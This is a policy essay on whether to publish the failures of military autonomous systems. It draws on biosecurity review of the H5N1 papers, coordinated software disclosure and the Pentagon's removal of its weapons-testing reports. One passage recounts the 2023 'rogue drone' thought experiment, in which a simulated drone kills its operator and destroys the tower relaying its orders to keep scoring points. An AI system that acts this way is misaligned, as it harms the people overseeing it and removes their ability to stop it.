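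An earlier paper, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), proposes that governments regulate explicit weapons research and military datasets but leave basic AI research, civilian models and ordinary hardware alone. It also calls for detailed public reports on what autonomous weapons can do, where armies deploy them and what happens when they do.

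If this argument is right, restricting disclosure of a limitation has a drawback that the illustrative model omits. Each restriction may be sensible by itself, but together they could leave fewer people able to find and fix the next fault. EFF, an American digital rights group, made a similar point in a 2018 white paper that urged armed forces to fund open international research on making AI systems more predictable. EFF also noted that an attacker can fool an image recogniser fairly efficiently without knowing its inner workings. Censoring general research on such attacks would therefore deprive defenders of more than it would a capable enemy.

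The argument that military AI makes research less open is much stronger than the evidence that this is already happening. Governments do restrict exports of AI chips, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues only predict similar controls on software and algorithms. In the United States, the exemption for fundamental research remains in place, although universities face more checks on their foreign partners. Companies also withhold a lot for commercial reasons. Hall and colleagues note that AI developers generally prefer not to reveal how they collect data and train their models. Developers would probably keep these details private even if they had no military customers.

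The threat looks most credible for university groups that depend on defence money or work with students and colleagues from abroad. They might protect their freedom best by accepting some narrow limits. If a laboratory published step-by-step instructions for defeating a drone that troops were using, and an enemy copied them, politicians would be under pressure to restrict far more than that one paper. Other researchers would lose little if the paper left out the product's name and the exact conditions, since the cause of the failure is usually the useful part.

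### Questions that decide a case

Anyone deciding whether to publish a limitation should first ask who, if anyone, can fix it. If only the developer has the model and the data, telling the developer achieves most of what publication would, as long as the developer acts. If the cause is a common training method, engineers in dozens of other programmes may need to make the same repair, and no official has a list of those programmes. Changing how a system is used can also be a remedy. If a model's labels are unreliable over snow, any crew can stop relying on them there, so every crew should hear about the problem, even if engineers never manage to retrain the model.

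An enemy's chance of finding the fault anyway is harder to judge. It depends on how often the enemy meets the system, whether it has captured one, and how obvious the pattern is. An enemy whose lorries keep surviving on snowy days may work out the reason within weeks, but it might never discover a paint pattern that testers found after a million trials on the developer's own computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attacker. Even if a major power already knows about a weakness, publication would still help a militia that doesn't.

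It also matters who could be hurt before a flaw is fixed, and how much they can be told privately. The test vehicle that does not stop for people lying down endangers its own crew, visitors to the range and anyone living near a route it uses. The case for a public warning is strong, because an enemy would gain fairly little from knowing this and the sponsor could tell everyone nearby to keep away without explaining the software. The paint pattern causes few accidents, helps an enemy a great deal and may take months to fix, so the details should stay with the people working on it.

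The snow failure is harder to judge because it endangers civilians, but disclosing it would also help an enemy. The team could publish the general finding that recognisers trained without snow do badly over it, and give the release number and failure rate only to the forces and engineers concerned. That would work if the army stopped using the labels over snow. If it kept using them, the farmers whose lorries look like armoured vehicles would remain in danger, and a restricted warning would not reach them.

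## Choosing a form of release: procedures from biosecurity and software security

A team could publish the general finding about snow but restrict the release number, as a compromise between a full paper and silence. Biologists have argued for two decades about how to release findings that could help someone start an epidemic, and software researchers have a routine for reporting flaws. Military autonomy teams could borrow from both fields, but a procedure designed for viruses may do harm if applied to a faulty drone.

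### Forms of release

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. In its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the board distinguishes three things that authors can change: what a communication contains, when it appears and who receives it. The table compares a full paper, which changes none of these, with the alternatives.

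| Form | What it preserves | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full paper | Other teams can repeat the test and look for the same fault in their own systems | Secrecy about the conditions in which the system fails |
| Paper without exploitable detail | The warning and the general cause reach everyone | Readers cannot check the numbers, and crews cannot tell whether their release is affected |
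| Delayed paper | Everything in the full paper, after time for repairs | Users whom nobody warned privately stay at risk until it appears |
| Restricted report | Full detail for people who can repair or avoid the fault | Outside criticism, and anyone missing from the list of recipients |
| No release | Secrecy, until somebody else finds the fault | All the benefits of a warning, and perhaps the finding itself |

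The finding can be lost when the student graduates and the contract ends, and the next team may fly over snow without knowing that anyone has tried it.

Withholding a detail is difficult because readers may be able to infer it from other details, a problem security officials call aggregation. Suppose the snow paper does not name the drone but thanks the Finnish institute, describes the British camera and mentions flights in January. A reader who knows which companies work with the institute could probably identify the drone.

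Delaying a paper loses the least in the long run, as long as somebody sets the publication date in advance. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reports that the microbiologist Michael Imperiale suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous information instead of releasing it immediately. Others at the workshop replied that it was better to work on countering the danger than to keep it secret. A team that finds a safety limitation can do both, since engineers can retrain the recogniser during the delay.

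Teams can also combine these forms. The recogniser team could send a restricted report now, publish a paper about training data in the spring without naming the drone, and make the full record public once no army uses release 3.2.

### How biologists review sensitive research

In the Fink report of 2004, a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that it thought needed review before they began. They included making a vaccine ineffective and making a pathogen drug-resistant, more transmissible or harder to detect. The Fink committee wanted university committees to do the first review, and preferred to leave publication decisions to scientists and journals.

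In February 2003, Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reported that 32 journal editors had called for authors to withhold data that could help someone develop biological weapons. The editors also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to verify the results, which conflicts with the first aim whenever the method itself is dangerous.

The government moved more slowly. NSABB proposed an oversight system in 2007 and, according to *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, was still waiting for an official response in late 2011, when two influenza papers made the matter urgent. A March 2012 policy then required agencies to check their projects on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of experiment. In *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, Gottron and Shea (2012) report that the National Institutes of Health (NIH),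 the main American funder of medical research, found 785 projects that used the listed agents and classed ten as of concern. Gottron and Shea warned that reviewers who spend nearly all their time on harmless projects may start to expect every project to be harmless.

In 2014 the government gave universities a formal role in the review, reasoning that they know the most about the research in their own laboratories (Federal Register, 2014). From 2017 a health department panel was supposed to review the riskiest work on potential pandemic pathogens. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, complains that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The panel may have been lax, or funders may have rejected the worst proposals before the panel saw them.

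A May 2024 policy combined these schemes. It covered research that others could misuse and, with stricter review, research that could make a pandemic pathogen more dangerous. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a replacement policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order defines such research by whether it makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied biosafety staff's views of the 2024 policy, describe it as "quickly rescinded".

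The current rules, dated 20 July, are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They bar federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. The list resembles Fink's but adds the recreation of extinct pathogens.

Research that might have such a result is allowed only after review. The lead researcher first declares in writing whether the policy applies. A university committee of at least five experts without conflicts of interest helps the researcher weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan for keeping the work within the rules. A single national board then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that the policy did not apply. If an experiment unexpectedly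 appears to have a prohibited result, the researcher must stop the work and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. Failure to report it can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy's main control now applies to the experiment, long before there is a paper, and the policy contains much less about publication. A researcher's plan may include telling a journal about the risk before submitting a paper, and editors "could consider" stricter review. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, adds that the policy is not intended to impede publication.

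It is too early to judge how well this works. The national board was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance by 17 November, while universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will confuse researchers. In September, Huxiu's Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) said that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

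### The H5N1 papers

The influenza papers that led the government to act in 2012 came from teams led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam. The teams had independently made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely passes from one person to another, but 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections by May 2012 had died. NIH had funded both teams but did not realise the results would be sensitive until the teams submitted their papers to *Nature* and *Science*.

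In late 2011 NSABB unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never given such advice before, and the journals did not have to follow it. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the journals agreed in principle, if the US government found a way to send the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them.

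Nobody found a channel for sharing the full H5N1 results only with approved readers. Such a channel needs someone to hold the data, decide who may see it and punish anyone who passes it on. It also has to work across borders, which was especially difficult for H5N1 because an international agreement linked access to flu virus samples with sharing the benefits of research on them. Countries that could not see the results might therefore have stopped sending samples. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 decided that restricted sharing was impractical and recommended publishing both papers in full. When NSABB met again in late March, it learned that officials were still looking for a channel.

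By then the authors had revised their papers and the board had received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes. The majority thought that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both airborne and highly lethal, and that the data could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The minority, who had seen the same evidence, concluded that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as harmful as its natural parent and doubted that surveillance was good enough to use the data soon.

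Michael Osterholm, one of the six board members who voted against Fouchier's paper, later objected to the meeting's agenda and choice of speakers, according to the Canadian news site 660 CityNews (2012). NIH, which had paid for the research and supplied the board's staff, denied trying to steer the decision.

Both papers appeared by the end of June 2012. *Nature* decided that it would not redact key findings in future papers or send them only to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, told the National Academies in 2016 that redaction prevents peer review and follow-up research. The journal had sought technical assessments of six potentially dangerous papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none because of the risk.

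The Dutch government used export controls, treating Fouchier's manuscript as technology that he needed a licence to send abroad. In *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, from the American infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, he said that he would never apply for one. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without a licence. He soon applied under protest, and slides published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, show that he received the licence in April 2012.

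His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to overturn the requirement. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the judges said exceptions to export rules should be interpreted strictly and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic research. An appeal court annulled the ruling in mid-2015 because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no case. This left unsettled whether a government can require a licence for a scientific paper, although Dutch officials thought the litigation had vindicated them.

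### Reporting laboratory accidents

A laboratory accident is a closer parallel to a system failure than a dangerous paper is. In an accident, someone is hurt or nearly hurt, the cause often involves both equipment and habits, and a warning can help other laboratories without teaching an attacker much.

American laboratories that work with "select agents", pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous, must report any theft, loss or release. The National Academies give figures for 2004 to 2010, when about 10,000 people worked with these agents.

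| Event | Number, 2004 to 2010 |
| --- | --- |
| Thefts | 0 |
| Lost shipments | 1 of 3,412 |
| Infections caught in the laboratory | 11 |
| Deaths from those infections | 0 |
| Other people infected as a result | 0 |

That is about one infection for every 900 workers over seven years. Most of the 11 infections occurred outside high-containment facilities, in laboratories that did not usually handle such dangerous organisms and whose staff may have lacked the training. A university team that borrows a military test vehicle for a week could be in a similar position.

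The absence of deaths is weaker evidence than it seems. Eleven infections without a death are consistent with a fatality rate of up to about 24%, by the method the testers used for the recogniser's clean runs. The counts also include only what people noticed and reported. Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety expert at the University of Chicago, told the National Academies that laboratories under-report accidents and infections.

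There was no national requirement to report near misses, and some experts thought that the punitive tone of the select-agent rules discouraged people from reporting them voluntarily. A warning can also be delayed inside an organisation. In 2014 a laboratory at the CDC, the US public health agency, accidentally contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. After its chickens died, the Department of Agriculture laboratory told the CDC laboratory in May what had happened, but senior CDC officials did not find out until July.

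After this and other lapses that year, a federal panel recommended a voluntary, anonymous and non-punitive reporting system for research laboratories, similar to NASA's scheme for pilots. Military autonomy teams could use either as a model for reporting near misses, with extra safeguards in small programmes.

### Testing the analogy

Unlike the H5N1 papers, which described how to create a danger, the snow record describes a weakness in a system that already exists. This difference matters most when deciding whether to do the research at all. Biosecurity rules can prevent harm by stopping an experiment, which is the main purpose of the 2026 policy. But if nobody tests the recogniser over snow, it will still fail there, and its crews will discover the weakness when they use it.

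Some biological findings do concern weaknesses. In 2005 the US health department tried unsuccessfully to dissuade a journal from publishing a mathematical model of an attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. Like the snow record, that paper exposed a gap in the country's defences. Some autonomy research, meanwhile, creates new capabilities. A general method for designing paint patterns that fool recognisers could work against systems its inventors never tested, so it resembles the H5N1 papers more than the snow record does.

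| | Airborne H5N1 | Snow failure | Method for designing deceptive paint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What secrecy protects | Instructions for creating a danger | A weakness in one's own system | A way to attack many systems |
| Who is endangered | Potentially everyone | Troops, allies and civilians near the drone | Anyone who relies on a vulnerable recogniser |
| Remedy | Vaccines and drugs, but in 2012 not enough for a pandemic | Ignore the labels over snow now, and retrain later | Each developer has to test and retrain, perhaps with only partial success |
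| If nobody does the research | The danger may never arise, unless nature produces it | The danger remains and nobody knows | Enemies may discover the method first |
| Who reviews the release | An outside board, staffed by the funder | Usually the sponsor | The sponsor, or possibly nobody |

Reviewers of military findings are generally less independent than those in biology. NSABB's voting members came mostly from universities and companies, the board published its votes, and Osterholm could criticise the process openly. A sponsor reviewing the snow paper has paid for the recogniser and may have to explain the failure to its superiors. The 2026 biosecurity board includes officials, but the government must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. A defence ministry could adopt the same rule if it gave security clearances to enough people outside its programmes.

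Early planning is the easiest procedure to transfer. NSABB advised reviewing research while scientists are still designing it and throughout the project. Before the winter flights, the recogniser team and its sponsor could agree which results to publish, who should receive the rest, and who will settle any disputes. They are more likely to agree while neither side knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

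The duty to stop and report within 24 hours would also work well for any failure that could injure someone. Random audits of teams that declare they have nothing to report would work well too. If auditors picked a quarter of all declarations at random each year, a manager who hid a limitation for five years would have about a 24% chance of escaping every audit.

NSABB's decision chart would need changes before reviewers could use it for weapons' limitations. Under the chart, reviewers stop weighing benefits and choose "do not communicate" in the rare cases where a finding could severely harm many people, is easy to use and has no adequate countermeasure. But withholding a weapon's limitation can also kill people, so reviewers should consider the harm to uninformed users from the start. They may reasonably decide against publishing a paper, but they should not keep the limitation from the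 weapon's operators.

Fixed lists transfer poorly from biosecurity to military autonomy. A list of 15 pathogens and toxins stays current for some time because their names and basic properties change slowly, but a list of sensitive recognisers could be out of date after the next release. Even in biology, the 2026 policy replaces lists with a broader judgement of risk, which makes the policy more flexible but also vague.

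Defence ministries have the restricted channel that biologists lacked. They can send the full snow record to cleared readers over secure networks and punish leaks. But the channel may not reach the Finnish institute, and it certainly won't reach the civilian group that maps snow from the air. A ministry has to decide in advance which recipients like these qualify for the data and how to send it to them, or it will face the same problem as the American officials in 2012.

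### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software researchers routinely deal with weaknesses in existing systems, so their procedures need less adapting than those from biosecurity. Hall and colleagues distinguish full disclosure, in which a researcher immediately publishes everything about a flaw, from coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and allows time for repairs before publication. Many companies now invite such private reports, and some pay for them.

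A person who finds a software flaw starts by sending the developer a description and enough evidence to reproduce it. If the developer doesn't answer, or if many companies' products have the same flaw, the finder can ask a coordinator for help, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The coordinator works out whose products are affected, contacts the companies confidentially and tries to get them to release their fixes at the same time.

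The finder or the coordinator also sets a deadline. CERT normally allows 45 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws, normally allows 90. After that, they generally publish even if the developer has not fixed the flaw. The deadline puts pressure on the developer and spares the finder repeated requests for more time. Publication then informs users whom nobody thought to contact.

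Ninety days is too short for many weapons, which may need months of flight tests after a repair. Two deadlines would make sense: a few days for telling crews when not to rely on the system, and perhaps a year for the repair. Automatic publication after a year could still endanger troops if the repair failed, so an independent reviewer could grant an extension, but only after seeing what the developer had done so far.

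Coordinators have less experience with learned systems. In March 2020 CERT published a warning that attackers can make classifiers trained by the most common method mislabel inputs of their choice. The flaw affected a whole class of systems from many developers and had no complete fix. In such cases a coordinator can do little more than warn everyone. Hall and colleagues add that researchers who report flaws in AI systems still take some risk, because companies' policies are uncertain and inconsistent.

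### A fault in a shared vision model

Suppose a doctoral student tests a vision model that anyone can download and finds that it often fails to detect people when the sun is low behind them. A farm machinery company uses the model to stop its tractors before they hit someone. A defence contractor has also built it into a weapon that is supposed to hold fire when civilians are nearby, but has not made this public.

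The student can easily find the model's publisher and the tractor company, whose manual names the model. Neither knows about the weapon. People download the model without registering, and developers retrain and rename copies, so nobody has a complete list of users. Retraining may remove the fault or make it worse, so each developer has to test its own copy.

A coordinator could reach the contractor without knowing that the contractor exists, by sending every cooperating defence ministry the same notice with the model, the conditions and a short test. Each ministry would check the notice against its own list of components and warn any programme that used the model. Ministries would not have to tell the coordinator whether they had found such a programme, so the student would never learn about the weapon.

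This works only if the ministry has such a list. Many software companies keep one, known as a software bill of materials. For a learned system, the list would also have to show which model each retrained copy came from. The Pentagon already accepts reports from outsiders about flaws in its publicly accessible computer systems, but it would also need to accept reports about faults in how a weapon recognises people.

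A timetable might look like this:

| Day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The student sends a description and test images to the publisher, the tractor company and the coordinator |
| 2 | The coordinator notifies other known users and the defence ministries |
| 7 | The tractor company warns farmers, and ministries restrict any affected weapon |
| 90 | The publisher releases a retrained model, and the student publishes the cause and the failure rate |
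| 180 | The student publishes the full set of test images, unless an independent reviewer has agreed to a longer delay |

The warning to farmers makes the fault public after a week, long before anyone can repair the weapon. The tractor company cannot leave people in danger to protect a weapon it does not know about, though the warning may be inconvenient for the army. A ministry that builds weapons from civilian components should expect only a few days between a private notice and a public warning. It also has to give the coordinator a contact in advance, or the contractor will learn about the fault from the public warning, at the same time as the enemy.

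The student should treat these dates as voluntary and keep the right to publish, partly because an enforceable veto over publication could bring the work under export control.

### What papers leave out

Researchers often describe a method's weaknesses in a limitations section. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs several large AI conferences, requires one. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors about limitations in a checklist and tells reviewers not to penalise honest answers. These rules help, but an author can satisfy them with a sentence such as "future work should consider more weather conditions", which is true of almost any paper. Readers would learn much more from a short table of the altitudes, seasons and numbers of trials.

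Reviewers may be unable to judge results that depend on restricted data. If a paper reports that a recogniser identified 98% of vehicles in military footage, reviewers usually cannot check how many images contained snow or whether the same lorry appeared in half of them. Authors can partly solve this by running the same test on public images and publishing both results. Reviewers can then check the method, but not the result on military footage.

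Researchers can also share their findings in closed venues. The US Defense Department runs a peer-reviewed journal with restricted readership, and the Military Sensing Symposia hold classified meetings. Reviewers there can see more of the evidence, but there are fewer of them, and many depend on the same sponsors as the authors.

Reviewers who see all the details may still miss a security problem. Imperiale told the National Academies that neither reviewers nor editors have the right training to identify dangerous biological research. Tim Stearns, a biologist at Stanford, said that few of the academics in his department knew about NSABB's work. A reviewer of AI research who has never worked with the armed forces is probably no better at guessing which detail of a recogniser's failure would help an enemy.

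A paper may also hide which military users need to know about a limitation. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined a collection of 7,187 documents from Pentagon calls for research proposals issued between 2007 and 2023. They argue that the label "basic research" makes it easier for academics to avoid thinking about military uses. For example, one fellowship call is for research without specific applications in mind, but the research must relate to long-term national security needs. In another call, the Air Force's munitions researchers seek ways to train recognisers on synthetic images of targets so that they work on real ones.

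Widder and colleagues studied the calls, not the papers that followed, so they cannot show how often authors leave out a military purpose. They also chose documents for close reading to illustrate an argument, not to measure how common the practice is. But such an omission would make disclosure harder. If a paper says only that its method improves training on synthetic images, someone who later finds that the method fails in fog has no reason to warn a munitions programme. Authors could prevent this by naming the funding programme and its intended use, unless the sponsor has a good reason to keep that secret.

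### The "rogue drone" of 2023

Conference talks usually get less review than papers, and a careless one can spread much further. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but its operator sometimes told it not to attack. By his account, the drone killed the operator, and when its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

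The society included the story in its published summary of the conference, and media around the world reported it. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment.

The failure mode he described is plausible, because systems trained to maximise a score sometimes do it in ways their designers did not intend. But some people will have heard only the original story and believed that the Air Force had watched a drone turn on its operator. Others will remember that officials denied it, and they may be slower to believe a tester who reports a real case, although nobody seems to have measured how much the episode affected trust.

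Hamilton could have avoided the confusion by saying at the start that nobody had run the simulation. A speaker who describes a real failure should say whether it happened in simulation or in flight, and in how many runs. Those facts would rarely help an enemy defeat the drone.

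## Publishing test results for legislators and the public

Members of Congress deciding whether to buy more drones are unlikely to learn about the snow failure from a research paper. Their main public source on whether weapons work has been the annual report of the Pentagon's independent testing office (DOT&E). Anyone could find these reports on the office's website for about 25 years, until the Defense Department removed the links on 30 July 2026.

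### An office that can report but not stop a programme

Congress created the office in 1983 because the armed services had been testing their own weapons and sending bad ones to the troops. The best-known example was the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam. The Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, was also doing badly in tests. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, recall this history in a letter of 12 August 2026 to the Defense Secretary (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The Senate approved the office by 91 to 5. Its director reports directly to the Defense Secretary and Congress, so the service that wants a weapon does not control what they hear about it.

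The office judges whether a weapon is effective (can do its job in combat), suitable (is reliable and usable enough) and survivable. But it can't stop a programme that fails, as officials pointed out in a CNN story carried by KTVZ, so its influence depends on who reads its findings. If the Defense Secretary and the relevant committees ignore a problem, publicity is about the only pressure left.

The law that governs the office, 10 U.S.C. 139, requires an annual report to Congress. The director may submit a classified or controlled version, but must at the same time submit a version that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". A second law requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must submit to Congress.

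### What the March 2026 report disclosed

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025. The office judged the effectiveness of 11 systems that year and found four (36%) fully effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. This is weak evidence of a decline, because if the true rate were still 53%, a group of 11 would contain four or fewer fully effective systems about one time in five. More worryingly, the office did not have enough data for a full assessment in ten of its 28 evaluations.

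Its findings on autonomy are scattered through the entries on individual programmes. The table gives four examples.

| System | What a reader can learn | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Launched Effects, small Army drones meant to work alone or in swarms | The Army cancelled a demonstration because of "technology immaturity" | Any test result, or which technology was immature |
| MQ-25, a drone that refuels aircraft from a carrier | The Navy wanted to base a production decision on data from a prototype that differed from the real drone | Any judgement of how well it works, for lack of data |
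| MQ-4C Triton, a surveillance drone | The Navy fielded five configurations without operational tests of their effectiveness | The nature of the faults in its signals intelligence system |
| LRASM, an anti-ship missile that finds and identifies its target with its own sensors | The Navy fielded it before finishing operational tests, and its live trials so far have been in benign conditions | How often it misses or picks the wrong ship |

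Air Launched Effects is the most autonomous of the four. According to its entry, the Army wants drones that can find air defences, act as decoys, attack, and divide up the remaining work if one is lost, without an operator stepping in. The Army scheduled a demonstration for the summer of 2024 and then cancelled it. The public has a detailed account of what the drones are for but only two words about what went wrong. In July 2025 the testing office stopped overseeing the programme because the Army had moved it to a faster purchasing route, so later results may never appear in the annual report.

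The MQ-25 entry is more useful. Legislators can act on it without engineering knowledge, and it gives a rival state very little it can use. The Navy's prototype had a different internal structure and fuel system, and Boeing flew it from its own ground station instead of the Lockheed Martin one that the fleet will use. The testing office, which had not observed the flights, told Congress that they were not an adequate basis for a production decision.

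The office can be precise about ordinary reliability. It reports that an infrared sensor pod for Navy fighters at first averaged four hours between failures, and 12 hours after two software updates. The requirement was 40 hours. An enemy who reads this learns that the pods break down often, but not when any particular pod will. But a report that a system fails over snow would tell the enemy when and where to expect failure. Many limitations of learned systems depend on conditions in this way, so they are harder to publish than a mean time between failures. This may partly explain why the entries on autonomous systems contain so few results.

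Even so, one general remark in the report is directly relevant to the snow failure. The office often approved test plans only with conditions, commonly because the plans covered too few of the environments where troops would fight, including the Arctic and the tropics. The summary does not name the systems, but a member of Congress could still ask every drone programme whether its drones had flown in winter.

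### Fewer testers and a shorter list

The department has restricted these reports before. It took them off its website after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although journalists could still get printed copies. Tom Christie, who directed the office at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He favoured putting the reports back online.

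In early 2022 the office issued its report in two editions, a public one and a fuller one marked as controlled unclassified information. *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, an article in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours military restraint, describes the marking as an attempt to weaken the office and reports that officials abandoned it after a public backlash. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Warren secured a provision in the December 2025 defence act restating the importance of keeping the annual reports public.

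The next change affected the testing itself. On 27 May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a reorganisation that cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support. His memorandum promised savings of more than $300 million a year, and the Pentagon said it was removing redundancies. (Some accounts describe a cut of about half, probably because they count people actually in post, including military staff.)

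The office also shortened its oversight list, which names the programmes it follows. Published counts of the reduction differ.

| Source | Before | After | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAO | 265 | 173 | 35% |
| POGO, a Washington watchdog group | 251 | 152 | 39% |

The two counts seem to cover different sets of programmes. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* counts programmes whose operational testing (trials by ordinary troops in realistic conditions) the office oversees. GAO's 173 matches the office's total for September 2025, which also includes programmes it oversees only for live-fire testing of how weapons damage targets and how well vehicles protect their crews. If so, about 21 programmes were on the list for live-fire tests alone. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* points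 out that the Army's new rifle was one of them. The counts also come from slightly different dates, so the match may not be exact.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, attributes the shorter list to several factors. Staff cuts don't explain every removal, because the Army had cancelled some of the programmes and others had finished their tests. GAO also found that the remaining staff had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. For about two months they had no access to the central store of test data, which a contractor had managed. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", a phrase that *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) also quotes.

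An undocumented shortfall is worse than a secret one. If the testing office writes a classified report on the snow failure, cleared officials can warn the crews. But if nobody in the office has time to break down the failures by terrain, officials won't know to warn them, and nobody may question the 2% average.

This gap particularly affects autonomous systems because the Pentagon buys many new technologies through rapid prototyping. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the main rapid route, according to GAO figures quoted by Warren and Norcross. GAO also recorded concerns that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing. It suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes in some form.

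### The removal of the reports

Amy Henninger, who became director after the cuts, ordered the annual reports removed from the public website, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Readers now need a Common Access Card, the identity card that the department issues to troops, officials and some contractors.

The department called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". It made the aggregation argument that adversaries could use AI and other tools to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences and infrastructure.

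Warren and Norcross replied that the reports were all unclassified, so they saw no justification for withholding them. They accepted that some findings have to be secret, but said Congress had always intended a public version as well. They urged Hegseth to restore the reports immediately and sent him 26 questions to answer by 26 August. In the last question, they asked what analysis had led to the removal.

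POGO argued that the removal appeared to break both the law on the annual report and the law on posting reports online. The second claim is less certain because the posting law exempts information that the Defense Secretary decides to withhold in the interest of national security, and the department might rely on that exception. The department would have more difficulty explaining why readers need an access card to see a report that by law needs no "dissemination controls".

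POGO also found that the department had removed the links but not the files. On 17 August, anyone who knew a report's address, or found it with a search engine, could still open it on the Pentagon's site. POGO collected the reports and oversight lists and published them in its own archive. A defence official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not deny that the old addresses worked, and did not say whether future reports would be public.

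On 31 August, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) still described the collection as open only to cardholders. It is not clear whether Hegseth answered the 26 questions. In July the department also blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter by calling its contents controlled unclassified information, but in October GAO published its audit of how the Pentagon oversees AI. Congress could use the 2027 defence bill, which was unfinished in early December, to require public access in plainer terms.

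### Does the aggregation argument hold?

One problem is that an enemy can combine details from separate publications. Suppose the annual report discloses that a drone has had no winter trials, a contract notice identifies the brigade that received it, and a local newspaper prints a photograph of that brigade arriving in northern Norway in January. None of these items would interest an enemy much alone, but together they show where and when to move vehicles.

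AI makes such connections easier to find. The annual reports for 25 years come to fewer than 10,000 pages, which five analysts could read in about a month. A large state could have done that at any time since 2000, and probably did. With AI, it can repeat the exercise every week, in several languages, against millions of other documents. AI also lets a militia do work that once needed an intelligence service. The department is therefore right that the danger has grown, though the increase is greatest from adversaries who were previously too weak to try.

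By the same reasoning, the reports are a smaller part of the problem, because a model that can search budget papers, contractors' press releases and soldiers' photographs will still find a lot without them. The department's public statements give no example of a profile that depended on the annual reports. The department could test how much the reports help by asking two teams to build profiles with the same AI tools, giving only one of them the reports, and showing cleared members of Congress the difference. If the team with the reports did much better, the case for restricting some of the reports' contents would be strong.

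Removing old reports achieves very little, even if the argument is right. Rival states have had years to download them, and the Internet Archive and POGO hold copies. In the earlier model of expected loss, withdrawal hardly reduces the enemy's chance of exploiting a fault, but it may reduce the chance that somebody presses for a repair. It mostly inconveniences people who had no reason to keep copies, such as local reporters, researchers and officials in small allied countries.

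No one has copied future reports yet, so withholding the next one would deny rivals some new information. It would also deny the public any independent account of whether the drones bought in 2026 work, at a time when the office has fewer people to find out. Members of Congress would still receive the report, but they could not easily quote it in a debate or ask an outside expert about it.

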